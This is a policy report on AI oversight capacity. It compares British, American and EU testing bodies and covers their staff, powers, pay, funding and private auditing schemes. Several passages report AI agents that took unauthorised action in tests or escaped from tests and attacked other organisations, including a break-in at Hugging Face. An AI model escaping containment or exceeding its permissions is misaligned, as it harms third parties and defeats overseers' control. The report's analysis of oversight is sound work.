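Developers use findings from the institute's tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none from the American centre. This is good evidence of British skill, but it is weaker evidence about American skill because developers decide what goes into their system cards, and the centre may have reported weaknesses privately that neither side made public. The two bodies have also agreed to share research and testing, so some of the British work may have benefited from American help.

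Developers give the institute access under voluntary agreements, and they can decide which version to supply, when to supply it and what the testers may publish. The institute's results on Mythos Preview changed after Anthropic supplied a newer version, which the institute could not have ordered it to hand over. If the institute finds a serious weakness, it has to persuade the developer to fix it or persuade a minister to put pressure on the developer.

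Developers have reasons to cooperate anyway. They get free testing from people with access to government knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons, and refusing would look bad. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. But these incentives are strongest when a developer expects its model to do well in testing. A company that is racing a competitor and suspects a problem with its model has more reason to limit access to a few days or refuse it.

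The institute is less independent of the government than a court or a central bank is. In February 2025 ministers renamed it and shifted its focus further towards security, without needing a vote in Parliament. They could also cut its budget or stop it publishing, as the American administration did with CAISSI. So far they have let it publish even awkward material, including its report on the AI agents that took unauthorised action during its own tests in July 2026.

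### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had binding powers, which the other two bodies lack. Until then the EU also relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. After Anthropic announced Mythos, for example, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait for the company to offer it access. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that requests for information and, where necessary, access would "become mandatory" in August.

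Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. Some reports give the maximum as 7%, but Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices and €15 million or 3% for other breaches. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, not €1.4 billion. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the same limit applies if a developer gives the AI Office misleading answers. The 1% that Christoph mentions is for misleading national authorities.

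The office quickly used its new powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The companies replied, and the office began to analyse their answers.

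It then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office sent these questions on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), though Bloomberg dates them to October.

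Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the office still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. More staff in Brussels could compare the reports and notice gaps, but they could not review activity that developers had not recorded.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So the office had not yet fined either company or said that it had used its power to evaluate their models.

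The first case may be about whether the Act applies at all. The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also describes this dispute. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during a test, but says they start to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Either argument will require engineers who understand how an agent escaped and lawyers who can explain it to a court.

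The Commission also faces political pressure. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States, so fining OpenAI or Anthropic could affect trade negotiations.

### How many people does the AI Office have?

Published staff numbers for the European AI Office range from about 40 to more than 140 because they cover different groups. The largest number covers all six of the office's units, including some that fund research and promote the use of AI but do no enforcement. The European Commission's page about the office lists more than 125 staff, and Virkkunen gave a figure of more than 140 in a more recent answer, from June 2026.

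Two units do most of the work on the AI Act. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, AI Safety, examines how developers manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Virkkunen said in June that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis reports that the two units had 71 people between them in August, which leaves about 30 for compliance. The safety unit, which would test a frontier model, therefore has between 20 and about 40 technical specialists. How many of them could judge a claim about a virus is unknown.

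In November 2025 the Commission planned to add 53 people to its AI Office, partly to centralise enforcement, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A July 2026 job notice from DG CONNECT (2026), the Commission department that contains the office, lists about 40 expected openings in 2027, mainly in the two enforcement units. These may overlap with the 53, so the two numbers can't simply be added together.

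If all 40 were new posts, the two units would grow to about 111 people, still well below the 160 supervisors Pour Demain recommends by 2030. The notice covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so the number of people who can test a model will grow by fewer than 40.

The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher. The panel evaluates models for the Commission and can formally warn the office about any it considers dangerous. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has become the Commission's chief scientific adviser on AI.

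Virkkunen called the panel together on 9 October to discuss the escaped agents, and Punto Informatico reports that the office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on the panel's advice. The panel gives the office a wider range of knowledge than 40 employees could have, but it adds little working time because its members have other jobs. If each member gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days of work, about as much as three full-time specialists. That is enough time to choose good questions and perhaps to check a disputed conclusion, but not to read the records of thousands of test runs.

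### The three bodies compared

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Roughly 30, estimated from its budget and from Transformer's comparison (July 2026) | 100 or more, by its own count | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, June 2026) |
| Wider staff | No separate figure | No separate figure | 71 in two enforcement units (Politis, August 2026); more than 140 in all (Pisonero Hernández, June 2026) |
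| Budget | $10 million a year (AP, November 2026); about $15 million with a loan (Transformer, July 2026) | About $80–90 million a year, implied by AP and Transformer | €46.5 million (Transformer, 2025) |
| Access to models | Voluntary, from at least five developers (Claims Journal, May 2026) | Voluntary | Compulsory where necessary since August 2026 (Pisonero Hernández) |
| Legal power | None of its own | None of its own | Information requests, evaluations and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (Politis, August 2026) |
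| Independence | Commerce Department unit, asked to report informally to the White House (AP, November 2026) | Part of a government department | Part of the European Commission |
| Published results | Stopped in June 2026 (Transformer) | Publishes test results and research | Has announced its information requests (ECO, November 2026) |

The British institute already repeats developers' tests and designs new ones, which are among the most demanding ways to check a safety submission. But it cannot require a developer to show it the whole submission, and it has no right to inspect a developer's offices. The EU's AI Office has the right to a developer's documents, but so far it has mostly asked questions. It could legally do much more, but testing a model on long tasks takes engineers and computing power as well as a legal order.

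The difference would matter most in a dispute. Suppose a developer rates a new model below the company's threshold for biological weapons, but a government specialist suspects the tests understated the model's ability. In London, the specialist could probably design a better test but would need the company's permission to run it on a version that does not refuse requests. In Brussels, the office could demand that version but might have to find an available biologist on the scientific panel. In Washington, the specialist could warn the White House, which might stop the model or ignore them, and the public might never learn of the warning.

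Giving the British testers legal powers might be easier than finding more experts for Brussels. Japan's new nuclear regulator became much stricter soon after a change in the law, while American nuclear inspectors take up to two years to qualify. But developers may share less with a tester that can punish them, as Ball argues, so Parliament would have to make access compulsory at the same time. The UK is also a smaller market than the EU, and a developer that disliked British rules could release a model there later or not at all.

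The EU has the opposite problem. Its power gives it access that a voluntary tester might never get, but it is short of staff to use that access. It can partly make up for the shortage by concentrating on a few cases, as it has done with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the office has to know enough about other developers to be sure it chose the right cases. Virkkunen told ECO that she knew of incidents at other companies.

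Even the best-staffed of the three has to develop testing methods. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. He said an agent asked to book a flight may book the right one but make a serious mistake while doing so.

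## How can governments hire and keep these people, and who should pay?

Most employees of UK AISI can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The ceiling on the ordinary American federal pay scale is almost the same, at $195,200, yet the British institute has roughly three times as many technical staff as its American counterpart. Higher pay would make hiring easier for both, but salaries can't explain the difference. The British institute has a much larger budget, and it also removed some of the other obstacles that keep specialists out of government.

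### What keeps specialists away

AI companies pay far more than governments. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies is above $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood from a think tank allied with President Trump.

| Employer | Pay per year | Share of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| US government, ordinary scale | Up to $195,200 | 39% |
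| US government, including bonuses | Up to $250,600 | 50% |
| UK AISI, below senior leaders | Up to about $195,000 | 39% |
| EU AI Office, jobs advertised in 2025 | $55,000–120,000 | 11–24% |

The table makes EU pay look less competitive than it is, because EU staff pay very little tax on their salaries. Some newer EU jobs also pay better. In autumn 2026 the EU opened a competition for 240 AI specialists across various bodies, with pay starting at €8,911 a month, or about €107,000 a year, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* (2026). Candidates take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice test in their field and a written test, none of which would show whether they can test a frontier model.

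Slow hiring loses people who would have accepted the pay. Recruitment at the EU AI Office took several months in 2025, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. In the United States, anyone working on classified tests also needs a security clearance. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has listed the clearance system as high-risk since 2018.

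Citizenship rules further limit the pool of candidates. The Commission hires only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. American federal jobs generally require US citizenship, which excludes many of the researchers who work for American developers. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. Xander Davies, an American, leads one of its testing teams.

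Shares in AI companies are an obstacle to hiring that doesn't show up in salary figures. US law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a scientist who kept shares in OpenAI could not assess OpenAI's models. Selling the shares can mean giving up large gains. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and approaching $900 billion by May 2026. A $10,000 stake held over that period could have grown to as much as $2.25 million, less the dilution from later share issues.

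### Brussels and London

The EU AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026 (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, 2026, citing Politico). The Commission then chose one of its own long-serving officials, with a doctorate in neuroscience but no particular background in AI safety. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The office had filled neither post when it published its code of practice for developers in 2025.

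The office still attracted some strong specialists. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and UK AISI. But at least two members of the office left for UK AISI in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who evaluated models as a consultant to OpenAI before joining the Commission, had also left by August 2026.

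Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames the slow recruitment largely on rigid pay scales. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Politico that the office needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive salaries. The Commission is adding 38 people to the office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but it is looking for contract staff to fill the jobs planned for 2027. Hiring contract staff may be quicker than creating permanent posts, but it does little to attract people who would be giving up a secure job.

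Hogarth told Transformer that the British institute's founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like "great startups within government". It could pay more than the normal civil service rate. It hired well-known people, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, which probably made it easier to attract others. Many employees turned down far larger salaries at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty".

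The EU office can't copy all of this, partly because London already had a large community of AI researchers, while many European specialists prefer to work in cities such as Paris or move to the United States. Britain could also offer more interesting work, because developers let its testers try to break new models. The EU office had no right to demand access to models until August 2026. Its new powers may help it recruit if it uses them to test models as well as to request documents.

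### What special hiring powers can do

Salvador and colleagues argue that American agencies can already bypass many ordinary hiring rules, and that finding willing candidates is harder than selecting them. The main legal tools differ in what they allow.

| Tool | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | An agency can choose a qualified applicant without ranking them all | Does not raise pay |
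| Excepted service, "Schedule A" | An agency can hire fellows outside the normal competition | Two years, renewable once |
| 21st Century Cures Act (2016) | The FDA can hire scientists directly and pay them up to $400,000, the president's salary | Covers only the FDA |
| ADVANCE Act (2024) | The NRC can hire exceptionally qualified people directly and offer them more | Covers a limited number of people |
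| "Critical technical experts" | NIST can hire a few top specialists outside the usual rules | Expires in 2027 |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | An agency can borrow staff from universities and non-profits and share the cost | Excludes ordinary companies |

The American centre uses direct hire for technical jobs. In its advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, it asks for experience and does not count academic degrees, so a self-taught tester could qualify. But the job offers little security to somebody taking a large pay cut. It can last at most four years unless the employee competes for it again. The centre may also impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless officials certify in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest.

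The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, would extend NIST's power to hire critical technical experts by two years. But the bill would authorise only $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, so the centre might have little money to hire them.

Audits suggest that agencies need a plan for using such powers. In 2022 the GAO found that the FDA still had no agency-wide workforce plan more than five years after receiving its new authority. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's cyber agency had spent more than $138 million over five years on a program to retain cybersecurity specialists. Some of the money went to people whose jobs did not need those skills.

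Better pay can still help agencies keep staff. About a third of the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) left between 1998 and 2000, according to the GAO. In 2002 Congress let the SEC match the higher salaries of the bank regulators, and departures fell, though part of the drop must have come from the end of the stock market boom, which made private jobs less attractive. The NRC, by contrast, lost more than 400 people soon after the ADVANCE Act gave it new powers. Those powers can't reassure scientists who expect to lose their jobs in the next round of cuts.

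### The US Tech Force

The Tech Force is the largest recent American attempt to hire technologists quickly. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal employment policy, launched it in December 2025 to place about 1,000 people in government, mostly young engineers on two-year terms. It is a good test of how fast the government can hire, but it provides little evidence about how to recruit experts on frontier models, because its purpose was to modernise government computer systems.

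More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. OPM screened applicants centrally and gave agencies shared lists of candidates. By April 2026 the lists contained more than 700 people, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. About a month later, agencies had hired about 200 people but only about ten had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. By mid-November the programme had 500 engineers, half its original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

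The programme had far more applicants than jobs. The Energy Department wanted ten developers, but its budget was tight, so it was recruiting only a software engineer and a data scientist. It received more than 100 applications for the first job and around 175 for the second, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. It then had to wait for a certified specialist to approve the job description. Agencies pay the recruits' salaries themselves, so central screening can't help an agency without money for the post. Salvador and colleagues propose that Congress pay a third of each salary, at a cost of $50 million.

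Five hundred recruits also replace only a small part of what the government has lost. Between Trump taking office and May, more than 16,500 people in IT jobs left. His administration also closed or transformed several units, including the US Digital Service, which it turned into the US DOGE Service. The Digital Service had recruited technologists from private companies for terms of two to four years. In 2023, Sitaraman and Eyre called it an exemplary model and reported that it had 215 employees in January 2022.

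A regulator that hires specialists for short terms loses staff quickly even when nobody cuts its budget. An agency with 100 specialists has to replace about 50 a year if they serve two-year terms and 25 a year if they serve four-year terms. A tester from a developer may be useful within weeks, but an AI regulator's inspectors may need years of training, as the FDA's do. A bill introduced in the House in November would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

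### Can a regulator trust people who come from the companies?

Thirty-seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, support the Tech Force, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* (2026). They can nominate employees for temporary government jobs. Managers recruited this way take unpaid leave from their companies and may keep shares they have earned but do not yet fully own.

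OPM argued that almost anyone it wanted from private industry would hold such shares, and that making people give them up would be "unworkable". A criminal law forbids outsiders from adding to an official's government salary, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the arrangement did not in itself break it, since the employees had earned the shares before entering government. Ethics specialists were sceptical. One, Cynthia Brown of a watchdog group, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that such recruits might still be "beholden to an outside employer".

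The arrangement would be a poor way to staff an AI regulator, though it may do little harm if the recruit is rebuilding a housing department's website. An engineer on leave from OpenAI could not credibly assess OpenAI or its competitors. The separate law on officials' financial interests would in any case keep that engineer out of many of the agency's most important decisions.

Another problem is that regulators who expect to work in industry later might be reluctant to upset a future employer. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad raised this concern in a 2016 *BMJ* paper that followed 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. But they did not test whether these reviewers had been more lenient, and few employers outside the drug industry need what a former FDA cancer specialist knows.

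Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found more direct evidence in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), a study of US patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to work for, which makes it less likely that the firms just had better applications. Other inventors later cited the resulting patents less often, a sign of lower quality.

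The prospect of a private job can also make officials tougher. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on accounting cases. On the whole, those who later joined private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps because a strong record in court impressed employers. The researchers found some signs that lawyers who moved to firms that defended clients against the SEC had been less aggressive.

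An AI regulator might resemble either case. Only a few developers could offer its testers very large salaries, so testers would know which companies to avoid offending. But developers also need people who can find dangerous flaws, and a tester who had found one in a rival's model would be easier to hire out of government than one who had found nothing. A patent application usually has a single examiner, but an AI regulator could have several people review each model and publish their disagreements, as the FDA does. That would make it harder for one person to favour a future employer.

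The best argument for hiring from industry is that much of the relevant knowledge isn't published. Someone who recently worked for a developer knows how it trains models, which test results its managers take seriously and where its records are likely to be incomplete. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so an agency that refused to hire such people would depend on what companies chose to tell it, and it would have had to turn away Irving and Leung.

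Politicians may also distrust recruits from industry. The White House removed Collin Burns as head of the American centre after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Other researchers will have noticed that they could give up a job at a company for a government job that ends within days.

### What waiting periods cost

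In the United States, a former official can usually join a regulated company immediately, but may never represent it before the government in a specific case that the official worked on. Senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. A tester could still move straight to a developer and advise it privately on how to satisfy the agency. EU staff must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the institution can impose conditions or refuse permission.

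A stricter rule would ban testers from working for any developer for a year after they leave government. Suppose a tester could earn $500,000 at a developer and would earn nothing during the ban. That loss is equivalent to a pay cut of $125,000 a year over a four-year government career, or $250,000 a year over a two-year term, which is more than the whole ordinary federal salary. Most people would find other work during the ban, so the real loss would be smaller, but per year of service it would still be largest for the short-term specialists that governments are trying to attract.

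The agency could pay people during the waiting period, as some banks do. If 25 of its 100 specialists left each year and it paid each of them $195,200 a year, a one-year waiting period would cost about $4.9 million a year. A two-year period would cost $9.8 million a year, or about 12% of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress proposed for an equipped centre. Applying the waiting period only to companies whose models the person had reviewed would cost less.

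New recruits also have to stay away from cases involving their old employer for a time, normally one year in the United States. If a third of the testers had recently come from one developer, the agency would be short of people when that developer released a model. Recruiting from several companies and from universities would reduce the problem and make it less likely that everyone had learned the same habits.

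### Taxpayers, donors or developers?

The American, British and European bodies all depend mainly on public money. The New York Times puts the British government's backing for UK AISI at £360 million. Public funding keeps the agency financially independent of the companies it examines, but legislators can withdraw it. The cost is modest for a national government. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of its budget to it as the United Kingdom does.

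The American centre could get some money without waiting for Congress. The institute notes that NIST has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and that NIST's leaders decide how to spend roughly 70% of it. Other agencies could also pay the centre for tests. Both sources could help cover a year's budget shortfall, but the first takes money from NIST's other scientists, and neither is a sound basis for offering people long-term careers.

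A foundation could accept gifts from companies and charities. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create one to support NIST. The institute suggests using it for fellowships and joint projects with industry, while Congress continues to pay for the centre's main work. That division makes sense because a donor can stop giving after an unwelcome result, so an agency that relied on developers' gifts to pay its testers would have a reason to avoid results that developers dislike. Gifts from charities create less of a conflict of interest, but charities also have views on AI policy.

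Fees can raise more if they are compulsory. If a voluntary tester charged developers, they could stop sending it their models. Few AI laws impose such fees. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest. As amended in 2026, it provides for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires large developers to pay for its costs. An early version of California's SB 1047 would also have let a new state office charge fees, but legislators removed the office before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The main federal bills to strengthen the American centre rely on Congress for money.

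The EU's AI Act has no fee for supervising frontier models. The EU does charge the largest online platforms a supervision fee under its Digital Services Act, but it caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. This would be a bad formula for AI developers, which may spend so much on computing that they report no profit.

If five developers shared an $84 million budget equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year, about the cost of employing 34 engineers at $500,000 each. That would be a small expense for a large developer but might be a significant one for a smaller developer. The revenues below are invented to show how an equal fee differs from one proportional to revenue.

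| Annual revenue | Equal fee | Equal fee as share of revenue | Proportional fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $16.8 million | 0.03% | $38.8 million |
| $40 billion | $16.8 million | 0.04% | $25.8 million |
| $20 billion | $16.8 million | 0.08% | $12.9 million |
| $8 billion | $16.8 million | 0.21% | $5.2 million |
| $2 billion | $16.8 million | 0.84% | $1.3 million |

Under the equal fee, the smallest company pays a share of its revenue 30 times as large as the biggest company does. A proportional fee avoids this, but it would leave the agency dependent on one company for almost half its budget. The law would also have to define which revenue counts, because a company like Google earns most of its money from other products.

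The agency could also charge for each submission. With 20 submissions a year, the fee would be $4.2 million, almost exactly what a drug company pays the FDA to review an application with clinical data. But a developer could save money by submitting fewer models or describing a new one as an update, and the agency's income would fall in years with few submissions. An annual charge on every large developer would provide a steadier income.

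Whatever the formula, Congress should set the fee by law without seeking the companies' agreement, so that they cannot bargain over the agency's deadlines as drug companies do with the FDA. Congress would also have to protect the jobs the fees pay for, since the FDA's fees did not prevent its staff losses in 2025.

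## Can outside experts and private auditors do the work instead?

A government that can't hire enough specialists can ask outside experts to check the developers' evidence. Private auditors could do much of the testing, and they may recruit faster than an agency. But the record of such schemes suggests that auditors are much more reliable when a regulator checks their work, so the government would still need its own experts, though probably fewer.

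### Who chooses, pays and overrules

Outside experts can help a regulator in several ways, which differ in who has power over the expert.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who can overrule the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel, such as the FDA's committees or the EU's scientific panel | The agency | The agency | The agency's leaders |
| Government laboratory under contract, such as those that develop the NRC's computer codes | The agency | The agency | The agency |
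| Licensed private auditor | Usually the company | Usually the company | The agency, if the law lets it reject an audit |
| Evaluator placed inside a developer | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | The developer, a donor or the evaluator's employer | The developer can't change the evaluator's opinion, but it can limit access |

When an agency uses a panel or a laboratory, the agency is the client, but it still needs its own specialists to ask the right questions and understand the answers. A private auditor's client is usually the company, so the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. An outside evaluator working inside a developer may see much more than either, but only for as long as the developer allows it. All of these people are at least outsiders, unlike the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

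### A market in private regulators

Ball, who doubts that Congress would fund an AI regulator properly, wants private bodies to compete for the work. He drew on a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. His scheme would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission. Its members would include officials such as the director of NIST, and people from outside government whom Congress and the president appoint.
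2. The commission licenses private bodies that have the necessary technical and legal skills and are independent of the industry.
3. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security.
4. A developer chooses a body and applies for a certificate, or stays out of the scheme altogether.
5. The body audits each developer once a year.
6. Victims can't sue a certified developer for harm that a customer caused by misusing its model. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdraws the certificate.
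7. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that ignored violations.

Developers might all choose the most lenient private regulator. To discourage this, Ball would have every developer lose its protection from lawsuits when its regulator lost its licence, even if that developer had done nothing wrong. A careful company would then avoid a regulator with careless clients. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, and it may be unusable in practice. There are so few frontier developers that one regulator might certify most of them, and a commission would hesitate to revoke its licence if that exposed most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

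Despite this protection, a developer would be liable if a model it was using internally escaped and harmed someone, so Hugging Face could probably still have sued OpenAI over the July break-in. Ball also suggests that legislators could restrict the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

The commission would have no general power to write rules, but it would still have to judge whether an applicant could test frontier models competently. After an accident, it would have to decide whether the private body had been negligent or had missed something that any good tester might have missed. Commissioners would need expert advisers to make either judgement.

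### California and Illinois

California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's scheme. Its sponsor was Fathom, where he was a fellow. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that early versions would have had the state's attorney general license private certifiers for three years at a time. A certificate would have given developers a defence against lawsuits. Legislators weakened that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed it.

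Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use one, but those that do may pay it market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A court may consider an audit as evidence, but it does not settle the case.

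The agency must judge whether each applicant has enough expertise and sound methods. It must also set up working groups to advise on standards and criteria, and these will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Without specialists of its own, the agency may struggle to tell whether the engineers are proposing a method because it works or because their models do well on it.

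Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, take on an audit if they have an interest that would impair their independence, or punish employees who report wrongdoing. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. To do that fairly, it must be able to tell whether a false report was dishonest or a mistake.

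Even a register costs money to run. The state agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). For comparison, Congress gives the federal testing centre about $10 million.

In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would make audits compulsory for some AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker indicated that he would sign it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes the Illinois bill's terms. The bill covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls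 and reports any serious departure from the law's requirements, which include following the company's own safety framework. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

The audit mainly checks compliance. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had run every test in its framework, even if the tests were too weak to find a dangerous ability. Illinois would need its own experts, or someone else's, to judge whether the tests were strong enough. The bill also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditing has few. Trade associations that opposed AB 1405 called the field "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but the lack of agreed methods for testing AI agents supports their claim.

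### Federal plans and company pledges

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further than Illinois. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year to assess whether their safeguards were adequate and whether they complied with the law. The federal testing centre would license the auditors, review their results and refer violations to the attorney general. Developers would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. The centre would therefore have to judge which ignored recommendations were important enough to take up.

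The same draft would authorise $100 million for the centre, about ten times its present appropriation, so it does not use private auditing as a cheap substitute for government experts. By July 2026 the draft had not become a formal bill, and it had lost the support of most Democrats because of a provision overriding state laws.

The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September also provides for an outside auditor, but a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law. The independent committee that will judge compliance will have to decide how far to trust an auditor's favourable report. If the committee can't examine the tests behind the report, it will mostly be confirming that an audit took place.

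In an essay that same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can observe things that rarely reach a written report, such as how staff respond to an alarm. The closest precedent is the six days that researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI decided what the researchers could investigate during that visit.

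In June, Anthropic had already proposed stricter terms as a model for legislation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer and would see its most capable models and its full, unredacted risk report. The evaluator would then state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could otherwise publish its concerns freely, which METR could not do under its agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic also suggested that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer for money.

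If an evaluator published a disagreement, a government would need someone who could decide which side was right. It would also need to know whether an evaluator who gave a favourable review had seen enough to justify it.

### What makes an auditor honest?

Economists tested private auditing in an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and a report could cost as little as $200. This was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing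 them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly selected half of them for a set of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
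- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency returned to some plants without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements. Each reading had a 20% chance of such a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the technical agencies also took measurements at a random sample of these plants so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the plant was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

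The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

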